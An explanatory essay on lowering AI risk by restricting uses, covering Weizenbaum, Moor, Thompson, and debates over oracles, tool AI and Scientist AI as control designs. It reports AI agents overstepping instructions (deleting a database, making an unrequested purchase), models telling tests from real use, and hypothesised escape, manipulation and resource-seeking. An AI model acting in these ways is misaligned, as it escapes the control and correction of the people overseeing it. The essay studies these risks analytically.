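# Reducing AI risk by avoiding dangerous uses, and the dispute over which uses are dangerous

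## What does it mean to reduce AI risk by avoiding certain uses?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, answer medical questions and help run power networks. Some of this work can do serious harm when it goes wrong, and one way to lower the risk is to keep AI out of it. An army might let a system translate documents but not choose targets. A hospital might let it summarise patients' notes but not set drug doses. A *use restriction* is a rule, contract term or decision that excludes certain uses of a system in advance while leaving it available for others.

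People rarely had to decide which uses of AI to avoid while most AI was narrow, since a chess program can only play chess. General-purpose AI, the kind behind today's chatbots, can do many different tasks, so the people who build, buy or regulate it have to choose which ones it should do.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has proposed this kind of restraint as a strategy. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) advise decision-makers to avoid some deployments where a failure would be grave, and in other cases to give a system only the access and permissions its task requires. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

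### One model, four jobs

A *capability* is something a system can do, whether or not anyone asks for it. A *use* is a task someone gives the system in a particular setting, with particular access and authority. *Behaviour* is what the system does while running, including things nobody asked for.

Suppose four customers rent the same general model. A mathematician uses it to search for proofs, and a separate program checks every line. A school uses it to tutor a nine-year-old in fractions, in long conversations that no adult follows. A ministry uses it to draft the briefing that a minister reads before a decision. A power company lets it open and close circuits on the grid. The model has the same capabilities in all four places, so the copy that searches for proofs could also explain fractions or write a computer virus if somebody asked. (Some researchers hold that enough capability is dangerous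 whatever the task.) But the uses differ greatly. For example, the mathematician's proofs don't count until the checking program accepts them, while a command to the grid takes effect at once.

A use depends on the system's task as well as its setting. Stix and colleagues compare two systems in the same military, one that scans and transliterates archival documents and one that works inside a targeting system, and count only the second as high-stakes. They also distinguish access from permission. A system may be able to reach and read a social media site but lack permission to post. A restriction can therefore allow some actions within a use and prohibit others. For example, a power company can let a model recommend a switching operation but require an engineer to carry it out.

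We need separate terms for an AI system's behaviour and its use, because a system can cause trouble even in uses that few people would want to forbid, such as programming and shopping. One AI system deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to modify the code. OpenAI's Operator is an *agent*, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. It made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

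Anyone writing rules has to distinguish how people use an AI system from how the system behaves. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) gives the example of an agent that spies through webcams to help with a legitimate request. A rule about what people may request would not prohibit the spying. Rules on use bind people and mostly work through penalties after a violation, while rules on behaviour can also require developers to build the system safely beforehand.

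### Two other ways to lower the risk

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as the result of a chain of events. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, and an initial harm follows, then wider damage. Restraint in use interrupts this chain at the third step, while the main alternatives act earlier.

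One alternative to restricting uses is to make the system itself trustworthy, so that it does what people intend in whatever job they give it. This would make many use restrictions unnecessary, but it requires a training method that reliably produces the intended behaviour and a test that can confirm it, and researchers have neither. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe alignment (getting a system to act in line with human intentions) as an open scientific problem. They add that tests before release do not reliably predict performance in the world, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI site that argues for such lines, says that the developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their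 systems will never cross a given line. Stix and colleagues expect that even an aligned system might occasionally malfunction, so some risk would remain.

Governments can also require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, secure their models against theft and report incidents, regardless of how customers use the product. This works best when there are few developers to supervise and a model's dangers are visible at release, but both conditions are becoming less true. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

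A growing share of an AI system's ability comes from outside the trained model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) lists three sources of these gains: extra computing at the time of use, surrounding software, and access to restricted assets. Testing the model alone before release can miss all of them. Limiting a model's capabilities also hinders legitimate uses. For example, a model with no knowledge of virology is less useful to medical students as well as to bioterrorists. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023).

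People can avoid a dangerous use of AI without knowing what the model would do, as when a power company withholds control of the grid. That is much of the appeal for Stix and colleagues, who find no consensus on which capabilities lead to a loss of control, or at what level. But avoiding a use does require people who can recognise the danger beforehand and who hold something the use depends on. They must also keep withholding it when the use looks profitable, which can be expensive. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* modelled a very cold week in Europe, with AI adjusting the heating and cooling of commercial and industrial buildings. In the model, this more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. Anyone who declines such a tool gives up those gains and must rely on people or older equipment, which have failings of their own.

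Limits on AI use can be temporary. Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting automated decisions in certain industries and government roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials before approving a new drug.

### Who can abstain, and from what

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can train it to decline certain requests, forbid uses in its contracts, and cut off customers who break those terms. The AI company Anthropic ruled out US military use of its models for mass surveillance of citizens and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to McGill University's *AI red lines* (2026). A developer loses most of this control once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model and that its safeguards are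 easier to remove.

The organisation that deploys a model decides what the model connects to, which actions it may take alone, and when a person must approve. It can withhold access or permission to act alone even from a model whose weights are public. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. A company that adopts one of these tools still has to decide whether it can act on the grid or only advise operators.

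Individual users can withhold only their own requests, data and trust. Parents can stop using an AI tutor for their child, for example, but they cannot opt out of a power grid that a model controls or a law that began with a briefing written by a model.

A state can forbid a use of AI to everyone in its territory, and can decline to buy or run systems for that use itself. The EU's AI Act forbids emotion recognition in schools, as Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* notes, so a tutoring system in a French classroom may not infer from a pupil's face that she is bored. National bans mostly extend older law. The 127 prohibitions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) are concentrated where the underlying conduct was already illegal. States also control some of the materials that a dangerous use requires, such as known ingredients of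 biological weapons. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) raises the possibility that AI could get around these controls by finding ways to make such weapons from readily accessible materials.

### Three routes to harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In malicious use, someone intends harm. In a malfunction, the system fails or acts on its own. Systemic risks arise when many acceptable uses together weaken *human control*, which is people's practical ability to understand, approve and stop what systems do.

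A person who means harm will not abstain voluntarily, so others who control something that person needs have to impose the restraint. Bernardi and colleagues use the example of spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive emails to chosen victims to get a company's secrets. The AI developer can remove the criminal's access to its model, the state can threaten punishment, and the company can make its employees' contact details harder to find. Each step hinders or discourages the crime but does not make it impossible. Writing persuasive emails is a *dual-use* skill, meaning that it is equally useful for honest and criminal purposes, and a criminal can get it from a downloaded model.

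Avoiding certain uses of AI reduces risk most when nobody intends harm. Bengio and colleagues explain that for a system to escape human control, it would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Researchers are still struggling to measure propensity, but whoever deploys the system largely controls the opportunity. Restricting a system's uses changes where its failures happen, for example in a file of proofs instead of an electrical substation, but does not make the model itself more reliable. Stix and colleagues note that malfunctions are more severe in high-stakes settings, though not necessarily more common. They also see a limit to such restrictions, because more advanced systems may persuade people to grant them further access or get around the barriers in ways nobody has foreseen.

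Risks that build up slowly through many acceptable uses are much harder to block. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human work and cooperation. If AI takes over that work piece by piece, people lose this leverage, even if every system follows its instructions. Politicians might still formally make the decisions while looking to AI for advice on what legislation to pass, how to write it and what the law is. A rule that judges each use separately would allow every AI-drafted briefing for a minister, because no single briefing threatens self-government.

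RAND researchers found a small technical example of how reasonable choices can combine to produce a bad result. They ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, giving AI to more and more of its operators, and the performance of the whole grid began to decline. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of options, and those without it struggled to make sense of the unexpected moves.

Society-wide limits on AI's role, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions or restrictions on AI ownership of assets, could slow people's gradual loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a country that accepts limits alone may fall behind economically. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that scenarios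 like theirs assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If progress stalls, or people resist early, the loss of influence might stop well short of catastrophe.

### What makes a use look dangerous

Stix and colleagues call a deployment high-stakes when a malfunction would probably have severe effects, and complexity and lack of time would let it cascade before anyone could respond. Their initial list contains critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They also rank scenarios by persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. Bengio and colleagues look at how important the systems connected to the AI are, what the AI can reach, and which actions it has authority to take.

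The criteria for dangerous uses should also include scale, because one model can repeat the same mistake in every classroom that uses it. They should include consent too, which neither group lists, because people may object to a risk imposed on them even if they accept a larger one they chose.

| Feature | Proof search | Tutoring a child | Minister's briefing | Grid switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
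| Severity | Wasted effort | Poor teaching, perhaps distress | Bad national policy | Blackout, possibly deaths |
| Reversibility | Delete the file | Hard to unlearn | Repeal is possible, but slow | Power returns; lives do not |
| Speed | Time to check | Weeks or months | Hours or days | Seconds |
| Scale | One project | Every pupil with the same tutor | A country | A region, or several |
| Authority | None | Steers the lesson | None on paper | Acts directly |
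| Consent | The user chose it | Adults chose for the child | Voters had no say | Customers had no say |

A use can look risky on some features and safer on others. The briefing carries no formal authority and leaves time for second thoughts, but it can affect a whole country, and a busy minister may have no independent way to check it. Grid switching looks risky on every row. Of these features, the model's authority is the easiest for the power company to change. If an engineer has to approve and carry out each operation, a blackout would be just as severe, but the model could no longer cause one by itself.

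## Are there decisions a computer should never make?

Severity, speed and scale concern the effects of a system's mistakes, but the oldest argument for keeping computers away from certain decisions applies even when a computer decides correctly. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made this argument in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

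Weizenbaum came to this question through ELIZA, a program he wrote between 1964 and 1966 that held typed conversations in English. As Berry (2023) explains in *The Limits of Computation*, the program scanned each sentence for keywords and applied the rules that went with them. It ranked "everybody" above "I", so a complaint containing both words might get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". In its best-known version, ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' remarks into questions.

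People's reactions to the program alarmed Weizenbaum. In the book's introduction, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), he recalls that his secretary had watched him build it for months, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wrote that a computer might one day treat several hundred patients an hour. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of terminals, like telephone booths, offering therapy for a few dollars a session. Weizenbaum had assumed that therapists help by recognising a patient's troubles from their own experience, but Colby was proposing therapy without that recognition.

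### Right answers on the wrong basis

Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these might be correct. He objected that computers would make them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry 2024, *Judging Computation*). He set no upper limit on computer intelligence, but he thought it would stay alien to some human affairs because a computer's experience of the world differs from a person's.

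Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, condensed the book into two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot capture every part of human experience. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of those problems and empathy for them. Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on early medical software, doubted that the first premise was easy to apply, because people sometimes want officials to treat them as anonymous, as when they vote.

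In the same passage of his book, Weizenbaum added a weaker ban, writing that since nobody *now* knows how to make computers wise, people ought not *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom. Read literally, this ban would end once somebody built a wise computer, but the ban he worded as "always and necessarily" would not. The weaker ban is a *ban from incompetence*, which keeps a computer out of a decision because it would decide badly, while the other is a *ban from principle*, which applies however well the computer would decide. Weizenbaum's critics mostly answered the ban from incompetence.

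### McCarthy and the meaning of "cure"

John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, reviewed the book the same year. In an early draft, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made his position hard to determine. The historian Sarasin (2022) also found the book sweeping and contradictory. According to Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, McCarthy saw no objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders but does the patient terrible harm. He feared that patients of a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects.

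McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, would not call lobotomy a cure if it destroys essential parts of a personality, so he and Weizenbaum disagree less than their tone suggests. If a cure has to leave the patient's sense of self intact, a therapy that damaged it would fail by McCarthy's standard too, and a careful trial could look for the damage. But Weizenbaum also believed that machine therapy would change how a whole culture sees human beings, which a trial that followed individual patients could not detect.

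McCarthy thought work on computer therapists was premature until researchers understood the mind better, and he knew of no program he would support. But he asked whether even attempting one would be immoral if researchers took medicine's usual precautions to test its benefits and side effects. He also denied that different experience makes understanding impossible, pointing out that people who are both deaf and blind can develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. The comparison is weaker than he made it sound, because those people still have human bodies and childhoods.

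McCarthy also had a political worry. Weizenbaum had called it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge or psychiatrist knows that nobody could tell a computer. McCarthy wrote that once people regard a line of research as obscene, they start to ask how to prevent it. He wanted a definition of obscenity clear enough that a graduate student in AI could be sure of not committing it.

### Moor's case for looking at the evidence

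The philosopher James Moor thought that both enthusiasts and critics claimed to know too much. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) starts with whether computers make decisions at all. His example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, adjusted the formula as it gained experience, and eventually beat a champion. Moor counts this as deciding in the full sense because the program examined its options, evaluated them and chose one. He separates the *ability* to decide from the *power* to decide. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power. A computer gets this power when people delegate it.

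How well a computer decides is an empirical question that has to be answered separately for each kind of decision. DENDRAL, a chemistry program, could identify the structure of certain families of molecules as well as the best human experts, but in most other areas of chemistry it performed no better than a novice. Moor thought in 1979 that nobody knew whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decision.

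The evidence we need depends on the decision. Some decisions have *clear standards*, meaning people can sort the results into correct and incorrect. If a bettor routinely picks winning horses, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Other decisions have *fuzzy standards*. Nobody can count a professor's correct and incorrect grades, so we look at the professor's reasons for them.

MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics, showed how a computer might pass this second kind of check. It used more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion, and doctors could see how it had reached its advice. Experts sometimes disagreed about the right treatment. In a preliminary evaluation, they found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable in 75 percent of cases.

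Moor answered Weizenbaum by pointing out that judges and psychiatrists also work under fuzzy standards. A computer might one day justify its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice, and experts could then judge it at least as competent as themselves. This might never happen, but Weizenbaum had not shown it to be impossible. An outsider may lack information, but an informed outsider can be perfectly competent, and a computer that has never had an infection may still be competent to treat one. Moor also noted that the "bases" of a computer's decisions could mean either its inner workings or the reasons it gives, and that Weizenbaum had not shown that either must be unacceptable.

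Moor's test is harder to apply now because good reasons from a machine are weaker evidence of competence than they were in 1979. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules that had produced its advice, but a language model can write a fluent legal justification that does not reflect how it arrived at its answer. Berry notes that the reasoning of systems such as ChatGPT is often opaque.

### Three rules that fail

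Moor considers and rejects three rules that might bar a computer from making some decisions even if it has proved competent.

One possible rule is that computers should never make a decision that people want to make themselves. The rule has some appeal, because a computer that told us which shoe to put on first would take away a small freedom without any benefit. But if a computer could diagnose illness far better than doctors and save many lives, Moor thinks those lives would outweigh people's wish to decide for themselves.

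Another rule would bar computers from any task that people do better. Moor's counterexamples are tedious factory work and long space flights, where sparing people boredom or danger might be worth some loss of competence.

Moor challenges the most attractive rule, that people must always be able to override the computer. He imagines a world where computers drive all the cars and deaths and injuries fall sharply, but the accident rate soars whenever passengers take over. In that case, he argues, there is a persuasive moral reason to remove the override.

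In his example, passengers can't override the cars, but a government could still order the cars off the road if accidents began to rise. The example also assumes that somebody has watched passengers intervene often enough to know that they make things worse. That is plausible for driving, which people do every day, but much less so for rare emergencies.

Moor concludes that we should use computers wherever they serve our goals better than people would. The only decisions he thinks computers should never make are those that set our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. These include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and seeking truth. We judge every other decision by these values, and we have no further standard for judging a change in them.

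People also remain responsible, since nobody can sue a computer. They have to keep asking what a computer is competent to do, what evidence there is of that competence, and why it should decide instead of a person. Moor gives the example of a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided to lay off 20 percent of the staff, when the computer has only worked out which employees have the least seniority.

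### Can anyone keep values out of a decision?

Deborah Johnson, who works on computer ethics at the University of Virginia, argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025) that even Moor's one prohibition is impossible to keep. In her view, values are intertwined with the decisions computers make, so people cannot decide the values and leave the rest to the computer.

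Moor's own examples support her. A program that recommends a drug has to weigh the chance of a cure against the risk of side effects. A self-driving car weighs its passengers' time against the safety of pedestrians at every crossing. Both are choices about priorities, which Moor had ruled out for computers. Taken strictly, his rule would forbid the computer-driven cars he had just defended.

Moor could answer that the computer only applies priorities that people have given it. That answer works when people have stated their priorities precisely, but they rarely do. "Life matters more than speed" does not determine how fast a car should pass a school. Somebody has to turn the general value into a number, or let the system learn one from examples. A more practical version of Moor's rule would require people to set or inspect the important trade-offs and be able to change them. This rule would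 govern how people design and supervise a system, but it would not produce a list of forbidden decisions.

### Systems that nobody can test

Moor's method depends on evidence of competence. In *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (1985), Henry Thompson, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, pointed to cases where nobody can gather that evidence. He observed that society trains and evaluates doctors and pilots before letting them work unsupervised, and asked what the equivalent would be for a machine.

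Thompson's clearest example is launch on warning, in which a computer fires nuclear missiles when its sensors report an enemy attack. Testing this realistically would require something very like an attack, and a mistake could start a nuclear war. He sees the same problem in any system that must respond to rare events too quickly for people to step in.

Simulation cannot solve the problem, because the designers build it from their own list of what matters. If they left something out of the system, they will probably leave it out of the simulation too. A thermostat is safe to leave alone because temperature is almost always the only thing that matters. In 1960, by contrast, an American missile-warning radar that was working exactly as specified raised an alert after picking up echoes from the rising moon.

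Thompson also considered how much harm a failure would do. He thought automatic control of a power grid was probably worth the risk, since grids had a fairly good record and a failure would probably kill few people. He considered launch on warning intolerable, and doubted that any system, human or machine, could sensibly decide within eight minutes whether an attack was under way and how to respond. If he was right, the problem is the task itself, and giving it to a general instead of a computer would not help. Weizenbaum and McCarthy at least agreed that computers should not do things that nobody should do.

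Thompson thought a machine would need general intelligence to handle complex tasks, because it would have to notice when something normally irrelevant had started to matter. Today's general-purpose models can raise considerations that their designers never listed, which answers part of his objection. But he also argued that no ordinary test could reliably establish this ability, and that argument has held up better because today's pre-release tests are weak.

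### When should a ban end?

If we bar computers from sentencing criminals only because they do it badly, the ban should end once they do it well. An advantage of this argument is that supporters and opponents can agree in advance on what would change their minds. Similarly, a company that refuses a military use only because its model is unreliable has given no reason to refuse once the model becomes reliable.

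In practice, it may be hard to tell when such a ban should end. Courts can count how many released prisoners commit new crimes, but not how many sentences were just, so two people could study the same computer for years and still disagree about whether it was good enough.

Thompson's kind of ban instead lasts until somebody finds a realistic way to test the system, however capable the system becomes. A better missile-warning computer would still be banned, because it would not have been tested under attack.

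A ban based on principle would apply even to a computer with a perfect record. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* defends one version. It argues that we know torture is wrong partly because we have felt pain, and that a computer without such experience can know moral facts only superficially. The computer's decisions may be no worse than ours, but they differ in kind from those of a moral agent, whose victims can say that the agent has *wronged* them.

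Berry recounts that Weizenbaum had raised a related worry in 1972, that people have no basis for challenging a machine's output if no human is responsible for it. On either view, a defendant sentenced by a computer loses something, even if the sentence is the one a good judge would have given.

We can accept this only if we believe that who decides, or on what basis, matters apart from the result, and many people don't believe that. Moor judges the use of computers by its consequences for human values, and he would want to know how many unjust sentences we would accept to keep a human judge. Anyone who would accept only a limited number treats human judgment as one value among several, because holding the principle without exception means accepting any number.

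Even principled bans can depend on facts that might change. The Oxford argument applies unless somebody builds a computer that is conscious and feels pleasure and pain. A principle can also allow more than it first seems to. If the principle is that somebody must answer for a criminal sentence, a computer could still draft it for a judge who studies the case and takes responsibility, though even the draft is suspect if only a fellow human should weigh a person's guilt. People who campaign against autonomous weapons face the same choice of principles, and each would lead to a different rule.

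### Speech recognition, fifty years later

Weizenbaum also wanted researchers to avoid some kinds of work. The blogger Stephen Downes quotes two of his tests, which exclude work that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and work with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", such as automatic speech recognition. Weizenbaum added that these judgments had moral force only for himself. Buchanan objected that almost any research interesting enough to matter in the next century would have unforeseeable effects.

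Weizenbaum's reasons were specific. He thought speech recognition might be too expensive even for a large hospital, according to *And finally …*, a set of lecture notes from the University of St Andrews. He expected that the US Navy might use it to control ships by voice, and that others would build machines to monitor telephone calls. McCarthy accused him of saying that the Defense Department was funding the research to snoop on calls. Weizenbaum denied saying so, but he did believe governments would use the technology for snooping once they had it. He cited a 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency was intercepting nearly all cables, telexes and other non-telephone messages leaving the United States, and sorting them by computer. He thought telephone calls had escaped this only because computers could not yet understand speech.

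He was wrong about the cost. Millions of people now use the voice assistants Siri and Alexa at home or on their phones, and *Artificial Tikkun Olam* (2020) traces both back to Fred Jelinek's research group at IBM. People who cannot easily type can dictate instead. The paper also lists people with impaired speech or Parkinson's disease among the users of such systems, and warns that a critical error could cause an accident.

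Weizenbaum was right that the technical barrier to mass listening would fall. Software that takes dictation can also transcribe an intercepted call, and an agency can search transcripts of far more calls than its staff could listen to. How much agencies do this is largely secret, so the benefits of speech recognition are much easier to see than the harm he feared. A confident verdict in its favour would therefore rest on only part of the evidence.

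Speech recognition has even been combined with machine therapy, his other great worry. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* describes an OpenAI employee who had never tried therapy but, after talking to ChatGPT, suggested that therapy was probably like that.

Weizenbaum opposed developing speech recognition at all, so following his advice would have meant giving up its use for dictation as well as for eavesdropping. A law against transcribing private calls without a warrant would restrict eavesdropping while still allowing dictation. But it would have to bind agencies that work in secret, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they were obeying it. Weizenbaum's approach didn't require trusting those agencies, but it did require every capable laboratory, including IBM's, to decide not to build the technology.

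## Can a very capable AI be made safe by giving it only harmless tasks?

Weizenbaum wanted laboratories to leave some technologies unbuilt. Some people in AI companies have suggested almost the opposite, which is to keep building more capable systems but use them only for actions that don't seem immediately dangerous. A company would leave its system's abilities unrestricted and never give it a task in which the alarming ones mattered.

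Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, think this plan would fail. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outdoes people at nearly every mental task. They argue that a superintelligence built with current methods would escape human control and kill everybody. They answer the harmless-tasks plan in the book's online supplement, on a page titled *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* Their objection runs roughly as follows:

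1. To change the world's prospects, a use of AI would have to stop other developers from building a superintelligence that nobody controls. Such a use needs general ability.
2. General ability does not stay inside its assigned task. A system that can reason and plan well enough for such a use can also reason and plan about other things, including how to get free of its operators.
3. Nobody yet knows how to align such a system, so nobody can rely on it to leave those other things alone.
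4. A use of AI is therefore either safe and of little consequence, or consequential and unsafe.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI trained to drive red cars very well will be able to drive blue ones too. This supports the claim that abilities carry over from one task to another, but the argument also needs a reason to expect the system to use abilities its assigned task doesn't require. Their reason is that a capable enough system would notice that it could serve its goals better, whatever they are, outside its operators' control. They doubt that developers could prevent this by design, because developers grow an AI through training instead of assembling it from parts they understand. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether a very capable system must have goals at all.

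### An AI that only talks

Years ago, senior figures in AI suggested to Yudkowsky and Soares that a system with strong rhetorical skills could persuade politicians around the world to ban dangerous AI development. The system would only talk, so it would not need robots or a laboratory.

Yudkowsky and Soares dislike the idea of using an AI to persuade leaders on ethical grounds, but they also think it would take a very dangerous system. If an AI had a reputation for convincing anyone of anything, true or not, few leaders would volunteer to meet it after one had come out with completely different views. To persuade people who were on their guard, the system would have to predict their reactions to many possible remarks and steer them towards an outcome they were resisting. They think a system that could do this would need to be able to think at least the thoughts that people can think.

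Supporters of the plan then face a dilemma. If good arguments are enough to persuade politicians, people can make them now, and Yudkowsky and Soares report that officials in Washington have been more receptive than they expected. If not, the plan depends on a skill at manipulation that would be very dangerous if anything went even slightly wrong.

The dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which an AI helps a human campaigner find evidence, prepare for objections and translate a briefing without using superhuman persuasion. This help might do some good, but existing systems can already provide it, so it gives a company no reason to build a more capable one.

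The authors put AI that does alignment research in the same category as the persuader, because a system good enough to help would already need to be aligned. They make a similar argument about AI that invents powerful technologies to stop the spread of dangerous AI, because people would struggle to tell whether its blueprints were safe to build.

### An AI that only writes proofs

Proof search seemed the least dangerous of the four uses compared at the start, and it is also the basis of a more careful version of the plan. People would choose the statements for the AI to prove, and a trusted program would check the proofs, so nobody would have to trust the AI or even read most of what it writes.

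Yudkowsky and Soares ask what statement an AI could prove that would stop the next AI from getting hold of a biological laboratory and ruining the future. Some people answer that a worldwide regime should forbid every AI except those that write proofs for a checker. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this could perhaps work, but the regime, not the proofs, would then provide the safety. Others are confident that somebody will eventually think of an important statement to prove, and Yudkowsky and Soares reply that finding it is the hard part. No proof checker can assess "I am safe to use", because it is an English sentence. Anyone who could say in exact mathematical terms what makes a huge mass of computations safe would understand intelligence so well that they could probably design a safe AI directly.

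They accuse defenders of such plans of describing the AI as doing one narrow thing when discussing its dangers, but as transforming the world when discussing its benefits. They add that computers overtook people at chess in the 1990s without much effect on the economy, whereas ChatGPT, which is far more general, led people to expect a large one.

The chess example shows that narrow systems often matter little, but some have mattered a good deal. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can't hold a conversation, yet it earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Most people would probably call it important, but it didn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence, so it doesn't meet the authors' standard for changing the world's prospects.

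### Restricting something other than the task

Several researchers have proposed very capable AI systems that would be made safe by a built-in restriction. Nick Bostrom's design restricts the system's output, Holden Karnofsky's restricts its autonomy, Eric Drexler's restricts the scope of each task, and Yoshua Bengio's restricts the system's goals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses *oracles* in *Superintelligence* (2014). These are AIs that only answer questions, perhaps in text or with a single yes or no. Bostrom points out that even an oracle people don't trust could be of some use if they asked it for things that are hard to find but easy to check, such as proofs. For other questions, he suggests building several oracles with different code and information and comparing their answers.

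Bostrom also described the risks of an oracle. It would need a broad understanding of the world just to work out what its questioners meant, and it might word its answers to manipulate them. An oracle that aimed to answer as accurately as possible might try to acquire more computing power. Even a perfectly honest oracle could give its owner enormous power through its answers, and limiting it to text would not prevent this.

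Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, modelled the idea of a *tool AI* on Google Maps in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation where Yudkowsky worked. Google Maps finds a good route and displays it, but the user does the driving. A tool AI would do the same for any problem. It would calculate which action best served some aim, then tell a person what that action was, its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent would make the same calculation and carry out the action itself.

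A person can check an AI tool's driving route at a glance, but may have no real way to check its recommendation for a new drug or a national budget, in which case the person's approval would be a formality.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would not stick with tools. Having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, so businesses would let the system act on its own. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions also helps a system think. An agent can decide what to compute next, which data to learn from and which experiment to try without waiting for a person, as a tool must.

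OpenAI's experience fits Gwern's prediction. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), models that work on their own for long periods can take on difficult, open-ended problems, but the same persistence gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. This suggests that a company that built only tools would have to accept slower and perhaps weaker systems than its competitors had, though it doesn't show that a tool would be unsafe.

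Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of superintelligence from many separate AI services. One service might translate, another design circuits, and a third test the designs. Each would have a bounded job with limited time and resources, and some would help develop new services. Together they could do nearly anything people wanted, but no single system would be a general agent with long-term aims of its own.

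If Drexler is right, AI could be put to an enormously consequential use without any one system having general ability. So far, though, companies have mostly trained one general model and sold it for thousands of different jobs. Separate services might also begin to cooperate in ways nobody had planned, and the boundaries between them would then offer little protection.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, the lead author of the *International AI Safety Report*, and several colleagues proposed a *Scientist AI* that would try to explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Today's chatbots learn to imitate what people write and then to produce answers that people rate highly, and Bengio worries that this training encourages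 deception and hidden goals. A Scientist AI would instead try to explain why a person wrote a given sentence, considering whether the writer knew the truth, made a mistake or lied.

A Scientist AI could also supervise agents by estimating the probability that each proposed action would cause serious harm. The operators would block the action if that probability was too high.

This design challenges Yudkowsky and Soares most directly, because the system would be very general but is meant to have no goals that escaping would serve. It would fail if goals emerged in training anyway. It could also fail if someone set up an automated loop that asks the system which action would best achieve an aim, carries out the answer, and repeats, since the system would then be part of an agent. Gwern's point about competition also applies, because a system that isn't allowed to act loses whatever it could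 have learned by acting.

### Theorems with consequences

AI systems proved major mathematical results in 2026, and computers checked many of the proofs. Some of these results fit the claim that an AI confined to proofs would be safe but of little consequence. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had cared about the question for decades, but it doesn't obviously affect anyone else's life.

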